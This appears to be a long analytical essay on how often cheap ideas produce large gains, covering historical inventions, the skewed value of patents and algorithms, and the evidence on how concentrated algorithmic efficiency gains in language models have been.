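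**Glass bottles.** According to figures quoted in the notes of Sempere's *Added techprior database* (2020), the first commercially successful automatic bottle machine, from 1905, made 17,280 bottles in 24 hours with two men on each 12-hour shift. A team of six men and boys made 2,880 in a day by hand, so the machine made about nine times as many per worker. The cost per gross (144 bottles) fell from $1.80 to between 10 and 12 cents, a factor of 15 to 18. The inventor, Michael Owens, was a former glassblower with a small team, but he had a wealthy manufacturer behind him and spent years building prototypes.

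In 1856 Henry Bessemer announced that blowing air through molten iron would burn off its carbon and turn it into steel in under half an hour, without extra fuel. The price of steel fell from around £40 a ton to £6 or £7. Bessemer developed the process mostly with his own money, and William Kelly in Kentucky had been trying something similar since about the late 1840s. But the first companies to license it couldn't make good steel, because most British ore contained phosphorus, which the process didn't remove. Robert Mushet solved a separate problem by adding manganese, but the phosphorus problem remained until the late 1870s, when Sidney Gilchrist Thomas, a police-court clerk, and his cousin found a furnace lining that removed it. The fall in price overstates the gain for railways, which had mostly been using wrought iron, a much cheaper material than the old steel.

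**Aluminium** is probably the best example of a cheap idea. In 1886 Charles Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France, both in their early twenties, independently found that they could dissolve aluminium oxide in a molten mineral called cryolite and separate the metal with electricity. Hall did much of the work in a shed at his family's home. The American price fell from nearly $5 a pound in 1888 to under $1 in 1893. Chemists had produced aluminium with electricity in the 1850s, but batteries made it far too expensive, and practical generators arrived only in the 1870s. The idea had therefore been worth trying for perhaps fifteen years. Two people found it in the same year, which suggests that others would have found it soon. Hall's investors still had to pay for a factory, and large-scale production depended on cheap hydroelectricity and a better way of purifying the ore. The industry was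 also uncrowded, and the whole world was making only a few tons of aluminium a year.

Edward Ardern and William Lockett developed the **activated sludge** process at a sewage treatment works in Manchester in 1913 and 1914. They bubbled air through sewage, and the first batch took about five weeks to break down. They kept the sludge that settled at the bottom and added fresh sewage, and after many repetitions the bacteria in the sludge could break down a batch within a day. People had been aerating sewage since the 1880s, so someone could have tried keeping the sludge about thirty years earlier. The experiments were cheap, and cities were building full-sized plants within a few years. The practical gain was far smaller than thirty-five to one, however, because nobody had been treating a city's sewage by aerating it for five weeks. The process competed with beds of stones covered in bacteria,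 which worked reasonably well but took up a lot of land.

**Oral rehydration.** Cholera kills mainly through loss of water and salt. Doctors could already save nearly all patients with intravenous fluids, but those were scarce where most people were dying. In 1971 Dilip Mahalanabis ran short of them at a refugee camp in India and gave patients a drink of water, salt and glucose instead. About 4% of the patients died, compared with up to 30% before. The ingredients cost a few cents and had been available for centuries, but physiologists had shown only around 1960 that glucose helps the gut absorb salt, which gave doctors a reason to combine them. Researchers in Dhaka had run successful trials in 1968. Getting the treatment to people took longer than finding it. In Bangladesh, the charity BRAC spent a decade sending workers door to door to teach more than ten million households to make it.

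In 1956 the trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean put 58 truck-sized shipping containers on a converted oil tanker. Loading them cost about 16 cents a ton, compared with nearly $6 for loose cargo. Loading is only part of the cost of moving goods, so the overall saving was much smaller. Railways had been using boxes of various kinds for decades, so the basic idea was old and cost almost nothing, but making it profitable was extremely expensive. McLean borrowed heavily to buy a shipping line, and ports, railways and governments then spent years on cranes, new ships, labour agreements and standard sizes.

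Most of these ideas took little effort to think of, and some took little effort to test, but much of the gain needed further work by other people. In aluminium and oral rehydration, something else had changed shortly beforehand that made the idea practical, so these are not cases of a field overlooking a good idea for a long time. Activated sludge comes closer to that, since people could probably have kept the sludge in the 1880s.

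The sudden rise in American shale gas output was misleading, because it followed decades of work. Shale rock supplied only about 2% of American natural gas in 2000, but more than a fifth by 2010. Companies had been fracturing rock with high-pressure fluid since the late 1940s, and the federal government had funded research on shale since the 1970s. Mitchell Energy began drilling in the Barnett Shale in Texas in 1981 and worked on it for about seventeen years before its engineers found that a cheap fluid, mostly water, worked better than expensive gels. The change of fluid looks like a cheap breakthrough only if those seventeen years are left out. Producers then combined it with horizontal drilling, which had its own long history.

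### The missing failures

These histories all start from a success, so they leave out the failed attempts that a base rate has to include. The success rate would be 1% if the six ideas above came from 600 comparable attempts, but 0.001% if they came from 600,000, and we can't tell from these histories how many attempts there were.

Patent counts can't fill the gap, because many patented inventions worked but weren't very valuable, and most failed ideas probably never reached the patent office. One of Sempere's fifty technologies, the perpetual motion machine, has a clear success count. People have been designing these machines for more than a thousand years, often quite cheaply, and none has worked.

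## How unequal are the gains from inventions, papers and algorithms?

Case histories show what a large gain looks like, but estimating what share of all progress comes from large gains requires valuing a whole batch of inventions, including the ones that earned almost nothing. Economists have done this for patents, drugs and young companies, and computer scientists have done something similar for algorithms.

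### The money value of inventions

Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, examined eight data sets on inventions from companies and universities. The top tenth of each sample earned 48% to 93% of its total returns. Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, describe the samples in more detail. The largest patent sample covers 772 German inventions whose owners applied for patents in 1977 and thought each patent worth the 16,075 Deutschmarks in renewal fees needed to keep it until it expired in 1995. The researchers used surveys and interviews to find out what each patent was worth.

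| Sample | Cases | Share of value in the top tenth | Tail slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents on German inventions | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| German patents on American inventions | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Harvard patent licences | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Patent licences at six universities, by year | 350–466 | 91.5–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Start-up investments, first sample | 383 | 62% | 0.97 |
| Start-up investments, second sample | 670 | 59% | 0.90 |
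| Companies new to the stock market | 110 | 62% | 0.82 |
| New drugs, 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 |
| New drugs, early 1980s | 66 | 48% | 1.36 |

The tail slope comes from fitting a Pareto curve to the most valuable cases in each sample, and is the same as β in the model of research as random draws. A smaller slope means the largest cases are further ahead of the rest.

Part of the difference between patents and drugs arises because several patents often protect a single drug, so each drug's value may already combine valuable patents with less valuable ones. The drug estimates also assume the same profit margin on every product. If the best-selling drugs had higher margins, which seems likely, the true concentration was greater. The two samples of German patents leave out every patent that its owner let lapse. Including those would add many patents but probably very little value, so the top tenth's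 share would rise.

### Why the averages are unreliable

When a few cases hold most of the value, the average of a small sample depends mostly on whether it includes one of them. Suppose one invention in a hundred is worth $100 million and the rest are worth $100,000 each. The true average is about $1.1 million, and no sample of twenty can have an average close to that. A random sample of twenty has an 82% chance of including none of the $100 million inventions, in which case its average is $100,000, about an eleventh of the true average. If it includes exactly one, its average is $5.1 million, almost five times the true average.

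Larger samples solve the problem in this example, but they may not with a Pareto tail. If the tail slope is below 1, the largest draw grows faster than the number of draws, so the average keeps rising and never settles. Going from 100 cases to 10,000 would roughly double the typical average with a slope of 0.87, and multiply it by 100 with a slope of 0.5. Only the two drug samples have slopes above 1.

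The real distributions may not be quite this extreme. *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions* (Harhoff, Vopel and Scherer, 1997) compared three curves on the German patents and found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, fitted better than a Pareto. The average of a log-normal sample does eventually settle as the sample grows, although the sample may have to be very large.

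For the stock-market sample, Scherer and colleagues calculated the return on $1,000 set aside in 1983 for each of 110 technology companies that went public over the next few years. By the end of 1995 the investments were worth $534,580, slightly more than the $501,908 that the same money would have grown to in the NASDAQ index. Three companies (Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen) made up 39% of the total, and without them the portfolio would have done about a third worse than the index.

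The researchers' initial search, though careful, had also missed Microsoft. An investment of $1,000 in Microsoft would have grown to $129,958. Including this one company raises the sample's average by 23% and its lead over the index from about 6% to 31%.

Scherer (1998), in *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation*, points out that such unequal gains make it hard for investors to reduce risk by holding many projects. Scherer and Harhoff conclude that governments shouldn't judge a research programme by its number of failures, because a few big successes may justify the whole programme. If gains in machine learning are this unequal, a base rate calculated by averaging the gain per researcher-year over twenty ideas could easily be wrong by a large factor.

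### From money to technical progress

Money value is a poor measure of an idea's size because it also depends on the size of the market. A 1% saving in an industry that spends $100 billion a year is worth $1 billion a year, while halving costs in a $10 million industry is worth only $5 million. This may be one reason the slopes in the table are so low. By contrast, the productivity estimates that Kortum reports imply a β of 10 or more.

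Luck after an invention reaches the market can also produce very unequal outcomes without any large steps. Suppose a company's value either doubles or halves each year, with equal chances. After ten years a typical company is back where it started, but about one in a thousand is worth 1,024 times its original value, even though its value never more than doubled in a year. The share prices in the stock-market sample behaved somewhat like this. They moved roughly at random from month to month, and the slope across all surviving companies, with Microsoft added, fell from 0.96 at the end of 1987 to 0.47 at the end of 1995.

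Random success and failure don't seem to fully explain why profits are so concentrated, though. Scherer and colleagues re-examined data on research projects at 16 companies, where 57% of projects met their technical goals, 65% of those reached the market, and 74% of those made an adequate return, for an overall success rate of 27%. They then simulated 156 firms whose odds varied around these averages but which all competed for prizes of the same size. The top tenth earned only 24% of the profits, far less than in any of the real samples. More detailed simulations suggested that the prizes are very unequal, so some of the concentration probably comes from differences between the opportunities.

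### Hanson's case for many small improvements

By contrast, the economist Robin Hanson, who has debated the lumpiness of AI progress with Yudkowsky for years, says research on innovation clearly shows that most of the value usually lies in many small innovations, with exceptions such as nuclear weapons. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he gives the example of locomotives. As he remembers the record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, the biggest jumps make up only a small part of the total improvement. He adds that big ideas usually need many smaller ones to make them work, which spreads out their effect.

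In every patent sample, the top tenth of patents hold more than 80% of the value. This is weaker evidence against him than it seems, because patents leave out most of the improvements he has in mind. A factory worker who finds a slightly better machine setting probably won't apply for a patent, and thousands of such changes could be worth a lot together. A valuable patent may also get much of its value from small improvements that other people made later. The data therefore show that value is concentrated among patents, but show much less about how it is divided between patented inventions and everything else.

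Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo Zero as evidence for lumpy progress in AI. This was a program from the company DeepMind that discarded human knowledge of the board game Go and ended up playing better without it. Hanson replied that one large gain shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the overall distribution much, just as one big earthquake shouldn't change the estimated distribution of earthquakes. (He said that two large gains in a row would be stronger evidence.)

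This reply works only for someone who already expected an occasional gain of that size. A single such gain would be strong evidence against the view that large gains are practically impossible. The earthquake comparison is also awkward for Hanson, because the few largest earthquakes release most of the energy. If AI research resembled earthquakes in this respect, AlphaGo Zero would be unsurprising, but most progress would come from a few big ideas.

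### Could citations settle it?

Hanson proposed using citation counts to test whether progress in machine learning is unusually lumpy. He reasoned that larger advances attract more citations, so a field with lumpier progress should have more unequal citations. He quoted a paper in *Science* which reports that citations follow nearly the same curve in most disciplines, once each paper's count is divided by the average for its discipline and year. If machine learning were unusually lumpy, even if only in the last few years, its papers should depart from this curve. Hanson predicted that they wouldn't depart from it by much, but he didn't report any citation data for machine learning.

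By 2019 he was saying that citations are about equally lumpy in every field and "not that lumpy", since the most-cited papers get a fairly small fraction of all citations. He thought it most reasonable to expect future AI progress to resemble past progress in computer science and other technologies.

Citations don't measure gain. Researchers cite a paper because it supplies a standard dataset, reviews the field, or is already widely cited. The *Science* paper describes a model in which a paper becomes more likely to attract citations as it collects more of them. If this process produces the common curve, every field will have that curve, however large or small its advances are. Companies can also keep their best methods secret, so those methods don't get cited.

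In a later note on his post, Hanson raised another difficulty, that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field instead of its size. For example, two fields might each make 1,000 improvements, of which 999 are worth one unit and the best is worth 100 units in the first field and 10,000 in the second. If the best idea in each field gets 5,000 citations and the others get a few each, the citation curves are identical, even though the best idea accounts for 9% of the first field's total gain and 91% of the second's. Hanson thought citations were unlikely to follow rank so closely, and a few days later he suggested that data on patent values might be more directly relevant.

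In both fields, 99.9% of improvements are small and one is far larger than the rest, but small improvements produce most of the total gain only in the first. People can therefore disagree about the same skewed distribution because some are counting improvements and others are adding up the gains.

Telling these two claims apart requires knowing the share of the total gain that comes from the largest ideas, such as the top 1%. To calculate that share, we need to measure the gain from every idea, including the small ones that nobody wrote up. Where gains multiply, as efficiency gains do, the share should be calculated from the logarithms of the gains. It can't be worked out from citation counts or from the ratio between the largest idea and a typical one, because that ratio could be enormous even if the small ideas contribute most of the total.

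Even the right share wouldn't show whether progress was sudden. A commenter on Hanson's post gave the example of the first nuclear bomb, which needed many improvements that added nothing to the explosive yield until all of them were in place. The yield then went from zero to 22 kilotons.

### Algorithms as a comparison

Computer algorithms are probably the closest mature comparison for machine learning, and their gains are easier to measure than those of most inventions. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, such as sorting a list. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) uses 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace the history of 113 "families", each consisting of the algorithms that solve one problem exactly. It covers problems that textbook authors considered important, whether or not they had seen rapid progress, so its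 sample includes families that never improved and is more useful for a base rate than a collection of success stories.

They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it reduced how fast the worst-case number of operations grows with the size of the problem. For a list of n items, one algorithm might need about n² operations and another about n. Doubling the length of the list quadruples the work for the first but only doubles it for the second. The gain is the old number of operations divided by the new number, so it depends on n.

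Their history of the maximum subarray problem, the task of finding the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum, shows how this works. The statistician Ulf Grenander posed the problem in 1977 with a brute-force method that takes about n³ operations for a list of n numbers. The gains below are calculated from the growth rates, using base-2 logarithms.

| Improvement | Change in operations | Gain at n = 1,000 | Gain at n = 1 million |
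|---|---|---|---|
| Grenander, within two years | n³ to n² | 1,000x | 1,000,000x |
| Shamos, within two years | n² to n log n | About 100x | About 50,000x |
| Kadane, 1982 | n log n to n | About 10x | About 20x |

For a list of a million numbers, the total gain is a trillionfold. Three ideas produced all of it within about five years, accounting for 50%, 39% and 11% of the gain on a log scale. The problem has had no improvement of this kind since.

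Sherry and Thompson found that nearly half of algorithm families improved little or not at all, even on large problems. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, mostly because someone replaced a method whose work grew exponentially with one whose work grew far more slowly. One of these families builds optimal binary search trees, which are used to look things up quickly. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to about n³ operations for n items, and two other researchers reduced it to about n log n the same year.

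The comparison with hardware depends heavily on the size of the problem.

| Items in the problem | Improvement per year in the median family | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

In the median algorithm family, gains from better algorithms exceed gains from faster hardware only for problems with at least about a trillion items. Few users have problems that large, so faster chips helped most users more than better algorithms in that family did. This resembles machine learning improvements whose gains depend on scale.

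Individual gains were more abrupt than the yearly averages suggest. A single millionfold improvement, averaged over forty years, appears as steady growth of about 41% a year. Algorithm families had an average of only 1.44 improvements after their first algorithm, and Sherry and Thompson contrast these large, infrequent steps with the smooth progress of hardware. The chance of a step in any one year was low, at about 1.6% for an algorithm moving from n³ operations to n².

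Some of this lumpiness comes from the counting method. A change that makes an algorithm three times as fast at every problem size doesn't alter the growth rate, so the study leaves it out. An algorithm family could go through hundreds of such changes and still appear to have made no progress, so these data can't show whether small improvements add up to more than large ones.

The starting point also exaggerates some of the gains. The first algorithm in a family is often a brute-force method that nobody would have run on a million items, so a trillionfold gain over it is not a trillionfold gain for any user. But the gains in growth rate don't seem to be offset by extra work elsewhere. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the actual number of steps for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families, and found almost the same improvements. Exceptions include a famous series of methods for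 multiplying matrices, which have so much fixed overhead that apparently nobody has ever implemented them.

Like Sempere's 24%, the 14% covers a whole history, not the next few years. Transformations are also mainly possible for families that start out extremely slow, and only 31% began with exponential time or worse. Many of the others had much less room to improve. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the families already known, but the study found that discoveries and improvements became rarer after that. Some algorithms had reached a proven limit. The remaining ideas may also have become harder to find, or researchers may have moved to approximate methods.

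### Whole programs improve more smoothly

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) looked at the performance of working programs in logic problems, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems and machine learning. It found a much smoother pattern, with mostly incremental progress on a scale of years. Better algorithms contributed about 50% to 100% as much as better hardware where Grace could compare the two.

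In chess, for example, programs gained around 50 rating points a year over four decades, enough for a new program to score about 57% against one from the year before. Roughly half of this gain seems to have come from hardware. But on one rating list, nearly all the progress between 2006 and Grace's study seemed to come in a single jump, although changes to the list's rating methods may explain some of this.

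The average improvement on the logic problems hides large differences between them. Solving one means working out whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once, and a regular competition tests programs on such problems. Grace compared 189 problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions, two years apart. On average, the fastest program took 35% less time in the later one. But the change on individual problems ranged from almost nothing to a reduction of nearly 100%, and a few problems took longer. Times tended to fall more on harder problems.

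This probably explains much of the apparent conflict with Sherry and Thompson. They follow one precisely defined problem at a time, where a single idea can remove most of the computation. A chess or planning program combines many algorithms and handles many different inputs, so its progress is averaged over many parts. Most machine learning systems are more like these programs.

Some of the largest gains that Grace reports are in planning programs, such as those for linear programming. Linear programming finds the best combination of quantities within a set of limits, such as the cheapest animal feed that contains enough protein. According to figures Grace cites from Robert Bixby, a developer of such programs, better algorithms made one type of linear programming 3,300 times faster in the years before 2004, and better hardware made it 1,600 times faster. Together, they made it about 5.3 million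 times faster. The algorithms then improved little between 2004 and 2011.

In 2010, American presidential advisers made a well-known claim that gains from algorithms had vastly exceeded gains from hardware in many areas. According to Sherry and Thompson, the only evidence behind it was linear programming. Even Bixby's figures support only the weaker claim that algorithms contributed about as much as hardware did (52% of the total gain on a log scale). Linear programming is also a poor guide to algorithms in general, because people talk about it partly for how much it improved.

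Bixby's tests of a related program, CPLEX, show individual steps more clearly. CPLEX solves planning problems in which some quantities have to be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to send. Bixby ran versions released between 1991 and 2007 on the same 1,852 practical problems, apparently on the same hardware. Speed roughly doubled each year on average, but even in this mature program with many parts, some versions brought more than five times as much progress as others. A release can combine many changes, so a large gain from one version doesn't show that one idea produced it.

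Grace's findings on machine learning are now out of date. In 2013, accuracy on many tasks was improving more and more slowly, but AI Impacts later warned that progress had sped up. The other domains still provide a useful comparison, but only for the size of the gains. Grace could rarely find out how much work went into them, since even when a chess program belongs to one person, it isn't clear how many of its ideas came from others.

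Hardware may be part of that missing cost. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* suggests why the two have often improved at similar rates. There may always be plenty of decent ideas for algorithms, but researchers need fast computers to find out which ones work. If so, some of the gains that Grace attributes to algorithms also depended on spending on hardware, and an idea that looks cheap today might have been too expensive to test ten years earlier. This explanation can be tested because progress has slowed for chips that do one thing at a time but not for chips that do many things at once. If it is right, algorithms designed for the second kind should keep improving as fast as before.

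## How much of machine learning's efficiency gain came from a few ideas?

Researchers can measure efficiency gains in machine learning more directly than in most fields, because they can retrain an old design and count the computation it needs. Retraining large models is expensive, so many estimates rely on published results from systems that different people trained in different ways.

### Estimates of the total gain

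*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) calculated how much computation developers needed to match AlexNet, an influential image recognition system from 2012. By 2019 the amount had fallen by a factor of 44, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Chips improving at the original rate of Moore's law would have gained a factor of 11 over the same period.

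The 44x figure depends partly on how long AlexNet's creators trained it. If they had stopped after 62 passes through the training images, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a gain of 30x. The figure also depends on the performance target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that the measured pace of progress in image recognition can vary about tenfold between easy and difficult targets, because an early design might need almost unlimited computation to match a modern one.

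For language models, the usual estimate of the efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 is about 22,000x. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which collected more than 200 results on two standard sets of text. The paper estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Because the gains compound, halving every 14 months for ten years gives a gain of about 380 times, while halving every 5 months gives nearly 17 million times.

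Newer models generally had better algorithms and also used more data and computation, so Ho and colleagues had to separate these effects. To do this, they assumed that everyone had equally good algorithms in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that developers choose how much data and computation to use partly based on how good their algorithms are. Suppose one company has excellent algorithms and stays ahead with a modest amount of data, while its rival uses far more data to make up for worse algorithms. Someone who compares the two without knowing about this difference will underestimate how much data helps, because the rival's extra data will seem to have done little good.

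Underestimating the value of data makes algorithmic progress look faster. Suppose new methods reduce a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, by 4% in a year. To express this as an efficiency gain, we need to know how much extra data would have had the same effect. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, loss falls roughly in proportion to D^(−0.04), where D is the amount of data, so a 4% reduction would take about 2.8 times as much data. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed give an exponent of about 0.37 instead of 0.04, so 12% more data would be enough.

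Whitfill therefore roughly estimates that Ho and colleagues overstated the yearly rate of progress about ninefold. The rate is a logarithm, so dividing it by nine shrinks the total by much more than a factor of nine. If the correction applied to all the measured progress, the total would fall from 22,000x to about 3x.

He calls this a first pass, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The bias could be in the opposite direction if companies with the best algorithms tend to have the most data. In his simulations, true progress of 45% a year appeared as 93% or 16.5%, depending on the direction of that correlation. The full correction is probably too large, since later experiments found a gain of more than 3x even in tiny models.

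Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's lead author, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026 and acknowledged that the objection could be devastating. The estimates he collected range from around 1.1x to 300x a year, including their error bars. Comparing individual models can give absurd estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training computation. If that gain repeated every month, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

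Some newer estimates use test scores instead of loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale by assuming that a model's score depends on the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty. According to Ho's review, this method gives efficiency gains of about 6x a year, compared with 3x in the 2024 paper. The estimates may differ partly because test scores also improve with better data and with further training after the main run.

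Ho's own guess of about 10x a year seems too high if the gains came only from new algorithms. At that rate, efficiency would have improved about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but their designs aren't very different. He suggests that much of the gain came from better data and from a few algorithmic changes that became more valuable as developers used more computation.

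### Small changes to a small model

Gundlach and colleagues used ablations to measure how much individual changes contributed. They started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns.

| Change | What it affects | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier normalisation | When the network rescales its internal signals | 1.87x |
| AdamW instead of SGD | How training adjusts the parameters | 1.67x |
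| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | How the network represents the order of words | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | The function that units apply to their inputs | 1.17x |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | How the size of the adjustments changes during training | Under 1.05x |

None of these changes doubled efficiency, and their combined effect was smaller than it appears from the table. When the researchers reverted four of the components at once, to recreate something like the 2017 Transformer, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient, compared with the 3.55 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. They compare reverting a single component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine might work much worse there than in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines had improved.

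The combined gain over an LSTM, 7.9x, reflects the same kind of overlap. These combined figures also depend on the method. Using individual training runs instead of curves fitted to many runs raises the 1.33x figure to 2.7x and lowers the 7.9x figure to 5.9x.

The researchers didn't test every improvement. Estimates from other work suggest gains of roughly 2x from mixture-of-experts, 3x from better datasets and 1.6x from better ways of dividing text into pieces. Multiplying these by the 7.9x gives about 76x, still nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000x.

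### Two changes that became more valuable with scale

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes to test whether more computation could explain the difference. They subtracted 1.9, an estimate of the loss that no model could remove, from each model's loss and fitted a curve to the rest. The remaining loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for modern Transformers, where C is computation.

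The small difference between these exponents compounds as computation grows. Ten times as much computation reduces the remaining loss by about 14% for an LSTM and 19% for a Transformer. For the same 19% reduction, the LSTM would need about 24 times as much computation. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's computation therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The measured advantage was 7.9x at one level of loss and 29x at a lower one, and extrapolating the curves to 2017 compute budgets gives about 77x.

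The older Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093, so the later changes to its components seem to help by roughly the same factor at any scale.

The other improvement that depends on scale is in how developers divide a computation budget between a larger network and more training text. From 2020, many followed a rule published by Kaplan and colleagues. Under that rule, developers with 100 times as much computation would make the network about 29 times larger but use only 3.5 times as much text. Under the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, they would increase both about tenfold. Using a formula from Gundlach and colleagues, we calculate that switching to the Chinchilla rule makes training 1.2 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and nearly 18 times at 10²⁴ FLOP.

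They used 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as the typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and reconstructed the total gain at that scale.

| Source of gain | Multiplier | Doublings of efficiency | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla rule | 3.7x | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6x | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 11.7 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain on a log scale. The remaining 2.6x includes the 2x allowance for mixture-of-experts, which leaves only about 1.3x for the other changes that the researchers tested themselves.

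The Chinchilla rule is an unusual breakthrough because its gain comes from correcting an earlier mistake, the Kaplan rule. The gain depends on how many developers had followed the Kaplan rule, which is unclear, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge.

The reconstruction's figure is about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000x estimated by Ho and colleagues. The two are fairly close given how different the methods are, but both are so uncertain that this doesn't strongly confirm either one.

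### What counts as progress when gains grow with scale?

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines that everyone switches from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then, until 2025, trains larger models without changing the algorithms. If the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM is ten times greater at the training budgets of 2025 than at those of 2018, an analyst who uses the LSTM as a baseline will report another tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency over that period, even though nobody improved an algorithm.

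Gundlach and colleagues' series of mixture-of-experts models has the same problem because it improves every year relative to an LSTM but not relative to an ordinary Transformer. A forecaster could correctly extrapolate the improvement over an LSTM without learning anything about whether next year's algorithms will beat this year's.

A commenter on Byrnes's post doubted that the 2024 estimate makes this mistake. Its data include models trained at different times with similar amounts of computation, so if the later ones were no better, the statistical method should show no progress. This is reasonable in principle, but the commenter also noted that time and computation rise together so closely in the data that their effects are hard to separate.

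Because these gains depend on scale, developers with different budgets have also seen very different rates of progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms may have given an efficiency gain of only about 20x at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32x that Moore's law gives over ten years. The largest developers got gains in the thousands from the same published ideas.

### How far the reconstruction can be trusted

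None of the models in the scaling experiments had more than 29 million parameters. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips, and the 2023 compute budget is roughly 100,000 times larger than that of the biggest runs. Extrapolating that far greatly magnifies small errors in the exponents. Even if the measured advantage at 10¹⁶ FLOP is exactly right, a gap between the two exponents that was 25% smaller or larger would put the total between 485x and 35,860x. If the curves aren't fixed to that measurement, the range is 17x to 2.16 million x.

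The concentration is more robust than the total. In both sensitivity tests, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain.

More worryingly, the comparison may be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers, and very few did the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both designs, but they accept that better settings could reduce the gap or change how it grows. They had run into this problem themselves with optimisers. Researchers had long thought SGD was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until recent work found settings that removed most of the difference.

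The study also leaves out some kinds of progress. It stops in 2023 and counts only the computation needed to reach a given loss. Some changes that look minor by this measure make training more stable, which may decide whether a large run works at all. The researchers also didn't test different datasets, which may be the most important omission.

### Better algorithms or better data?

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that people often credit algorithms with gains that came from better training data. His example is Qwen3, which has almost the same design as Llama 2 but performs far better on tests. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's developers used much more text that resembled its intended tasks, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics and code data.

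This contradicts Gundlach and colleagues less directly than it seems to. They measured how well models predict a fixed body of ordinary text, and training on exam questions does little to improve that. A co-author replied to Millidge's post that they had never claimed to explain broader improvements in capabilities, and that nobody understands well how loss relates to test performance. The reconstruction could therefore be right about loss while missing most of what made models better at tests.

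Millidge proposed training old and new designs on both old and new data to see which mattered more. An experiment published in September 2026 did this on a small scale. The researchers chose a public model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2 and ending with OLMo-2. They trained different combinations and scored them on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice sets of questions. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in data gave a gain of 12.0x, and improvements in model recipes gave 3.7x. On a log scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

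These gains also seem to overlap. Multiplying them gives 44x, but the researchers' figure for changing both the recipe and the data is 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. In the raw test scores, however, they found that the two effects mostly added up independently.

They expect the balance to be different for large models. A small model can't learn much, so training it on carefully chosen text makes a big difference. A large model has the capacity to learn from poorer text too, and filtering too strictly could leave its developers without enough text. They also think many changes to model recipes mattered mainly by making larger training runs possible, an effect that an experiment on small models can't measure.

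The results also depend on the tests. A collection called the Pile did worse than the 2019 data, even though its creators designed it to be more varied. It includes patents, computer code and medical papers, which probably help little with general multiple-choice questions in English. A programming test might have ranked the collections differently.

The starting date matters even more for judging how concentrated the gains were. The Transformer was already in use by 2019, so the 3.7x excludes the largest change in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues. They estimated a gain of only 1.33x from later changes to the Transformer's components. Both experiments therefore suggest that public improvements to the Transformer have saved relatively little computation in small models. The gain from data averaged about 1.5x a year and came from several collections and filtering methods, so it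 looks less like one breakthrough.

Better data could also help explain recent progress that scale-dependence can't. Ho points out that capabilities rose in the year before his review without much growth in training computation, so older ideas had little extra scale to benefit from.

### Comparing hundreds of released models

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of the difference in the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, came from training computation, progress shared by the whole field, and the advantages of particular developers. They attributed the rest to the individual models.

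Shared progress produced an estimated 7.5x gain between the first and last parts of this period, but the estimate had already reached about 7.8x in the middle part and then stayed flat. For ten major developers alone, the regression estimate is only about 2.2x, and the data are also consistent with no shared progress.

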